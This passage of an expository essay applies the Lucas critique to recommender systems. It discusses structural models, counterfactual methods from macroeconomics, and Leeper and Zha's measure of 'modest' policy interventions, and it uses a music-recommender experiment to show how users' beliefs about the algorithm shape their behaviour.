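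A policymaker also needs more than correct forecasts. The bank's forecasts are correct at its stable point, but a different model still has a lower loss. Choosing between policies requires comparing the response map at several points, including points that have no data yet.

### Parameters that survive a change of policy

A more constructive reply is to build a model from quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. Economists call such a model structural, and it is the remedy Lucas had in mind. In his model of sellers, policy affects expected inflation and the unpredictability of prices, but he expects it not to affect how much prices vary between markets or how readily sellers shift production. An economist who has estimated the last two can put in the new 6% policy, set expected inflation to 6%, and correctly predict that output will return to normal.

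That last step requires knowing what people will believe. Lucas assumes that their beliefs match the true probabilities, which is plausible for a simple rule that has been in force for years. He concedes that his approach, too, gives no forecast for a policy that people don't understand or one meant to fool them.

If a policy affects people only through their beliefs, a model that includes those beliefs can stay the same when the policy changes. A sceptic could therefore regard a belief as just another hidden variable. Cen and colleagues used a short text to set people's beliefs, so a developer could collect data on how behaviour depends on them. But the developer would also have to predict which beliefs about a new recommender users will form from their own experience and from one another, which is harder.

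For the music service, a structural model would need each listener's enjoyment $U$ and their belief about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues did not try to estimate either. Clicks alone can't separate the two, because someone who likes every rock song may love rock or may be training the algorithm. Questions and experiments could help. But if the recommender also changes what people enjoy, $U$ shifts with the policy too, and the model would need a rule for how tastes change that still holds under the new policy.

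Some newer methods in macroeconomics need less theory. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, describe work from 2023 by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters. A researcher measures how the economy responded to several distinct policy surprises, including news about future interest rates, and combines these responses to predict the effects of a different policy. The Lucas critique does not apply to these predictions in a large class of linear models.

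According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026), it is sufficient that a policy affects private behaviour only through the interest rates people expect. For a music service, the equivalent condition is that listeners care which songs they will hear but not why the service chose them. A listener who stops rating songs out of distrust would violate this condition. The method also requires past announcements whose effects researchers can isolate, and a service that has never explained its algorithm has no such announcements.

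### Changes that people don't notice

If people change their behaviour only when they believe the rule has changed, a policy that doesn't alter that belief may be safe to simulate with an ordinary model. Leeper and Zha (2003) developed this idea for the Federal Reserve in *Modest policy interventions*. In their model, the public can't observe whether the central bank is following a rule with low money growth or one with high money growth. People infer the rule from the bank's actions and revise their estimate after each one.

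The effect of an intervention then has two parts. The direct effect is what would happen if everyone remained sure of the current rule, and an ordinary model can estimate it. The rest comes from people changing their minds about the rule, which is the part Lucas warned about. To judge whether the second part is likely to matter, Leeper and Zha compare the direct effect with its normal variation. If $e_1,\dots,e_K$ are the policy surprises in $K$ successive months, measured in standard deviations, and $C_s$ is the effect of a surprise $s$ months later, the measure is

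$$\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}C_s\,e_{K-s}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}C_s^2}}.$$

They call an intervention modest if this number is well between −2 and 2, because people have then seen similar interventions under the current rule and have no reason to suspect that the rule has changed.

The persistence of surprises matters more than their size. Suppose every surprise has the same lasting effect, so that all the $C_s$ are equal. Over 16 months, a single surprise of 1.5 standard deviations gives a value of about 0.4, while a surprise of 0.5 standard deviations in the same direction every month gives 2. Leeper and Zha also find, in their model of the economy, that a small but persistent intervention is more likely to make an ordinary model fail than a large but brief one. They find that many of the changes the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still have effects large enough to matter.

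Economists still rely on this idea. Wang considers forecasts based on a series of surprises most credible for short periods and moderate changes, and least credible when the surprises are large, persistent and all in one direction. Kitagawa and Martinalli show how easily optimization can produce a policy for which such forecasts are less credible. They calculated the best path of US interest rates for eight quarters from the start of 2006, using only data available at the time. The path required large surprises quarter after quarter, and they acknowledge that this makes it less credible that the public would have been surprised each time.

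A recommender company would face the same conflict, because small changes are the easiest to simulate but usually have the smallest expected gains. It would also have to know which changes its users are accustomed to. Taobao's limit on unusual search rankings was a similar precaution, but it applied to single actions, regardless of how long they persisted.

The measure of modesty also misses the effect of what people are told. It is based on what the policymaker does, and the public in Leeper and Zha's model learns only from actions. In the music experiment, all the listeners got random songs, so the recommender's actions did not change, but one sentence about the algorithm still changed how often they rated songs. A news report or a rumour among users could do the same.

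This complicates the trials that developers might use to measure the response map. If a company quietly gives a new recommender to 1% of its users, they will respond to the new recommendations but may not realize that the rule has changed. After a public release, users can share what they notice and adapt. More clicks in the trial also don't necessarily mean that users prefer the new recommender. Cen and colleagues point out that people may like the new recommendations less and click "like" more often to steer the algorithm elsewhere. Telling trial users how the new recommender works brings the trial closer to conditions after release, but it can't give them the beliefs that millions of other users will form only once the recommender is in general use.
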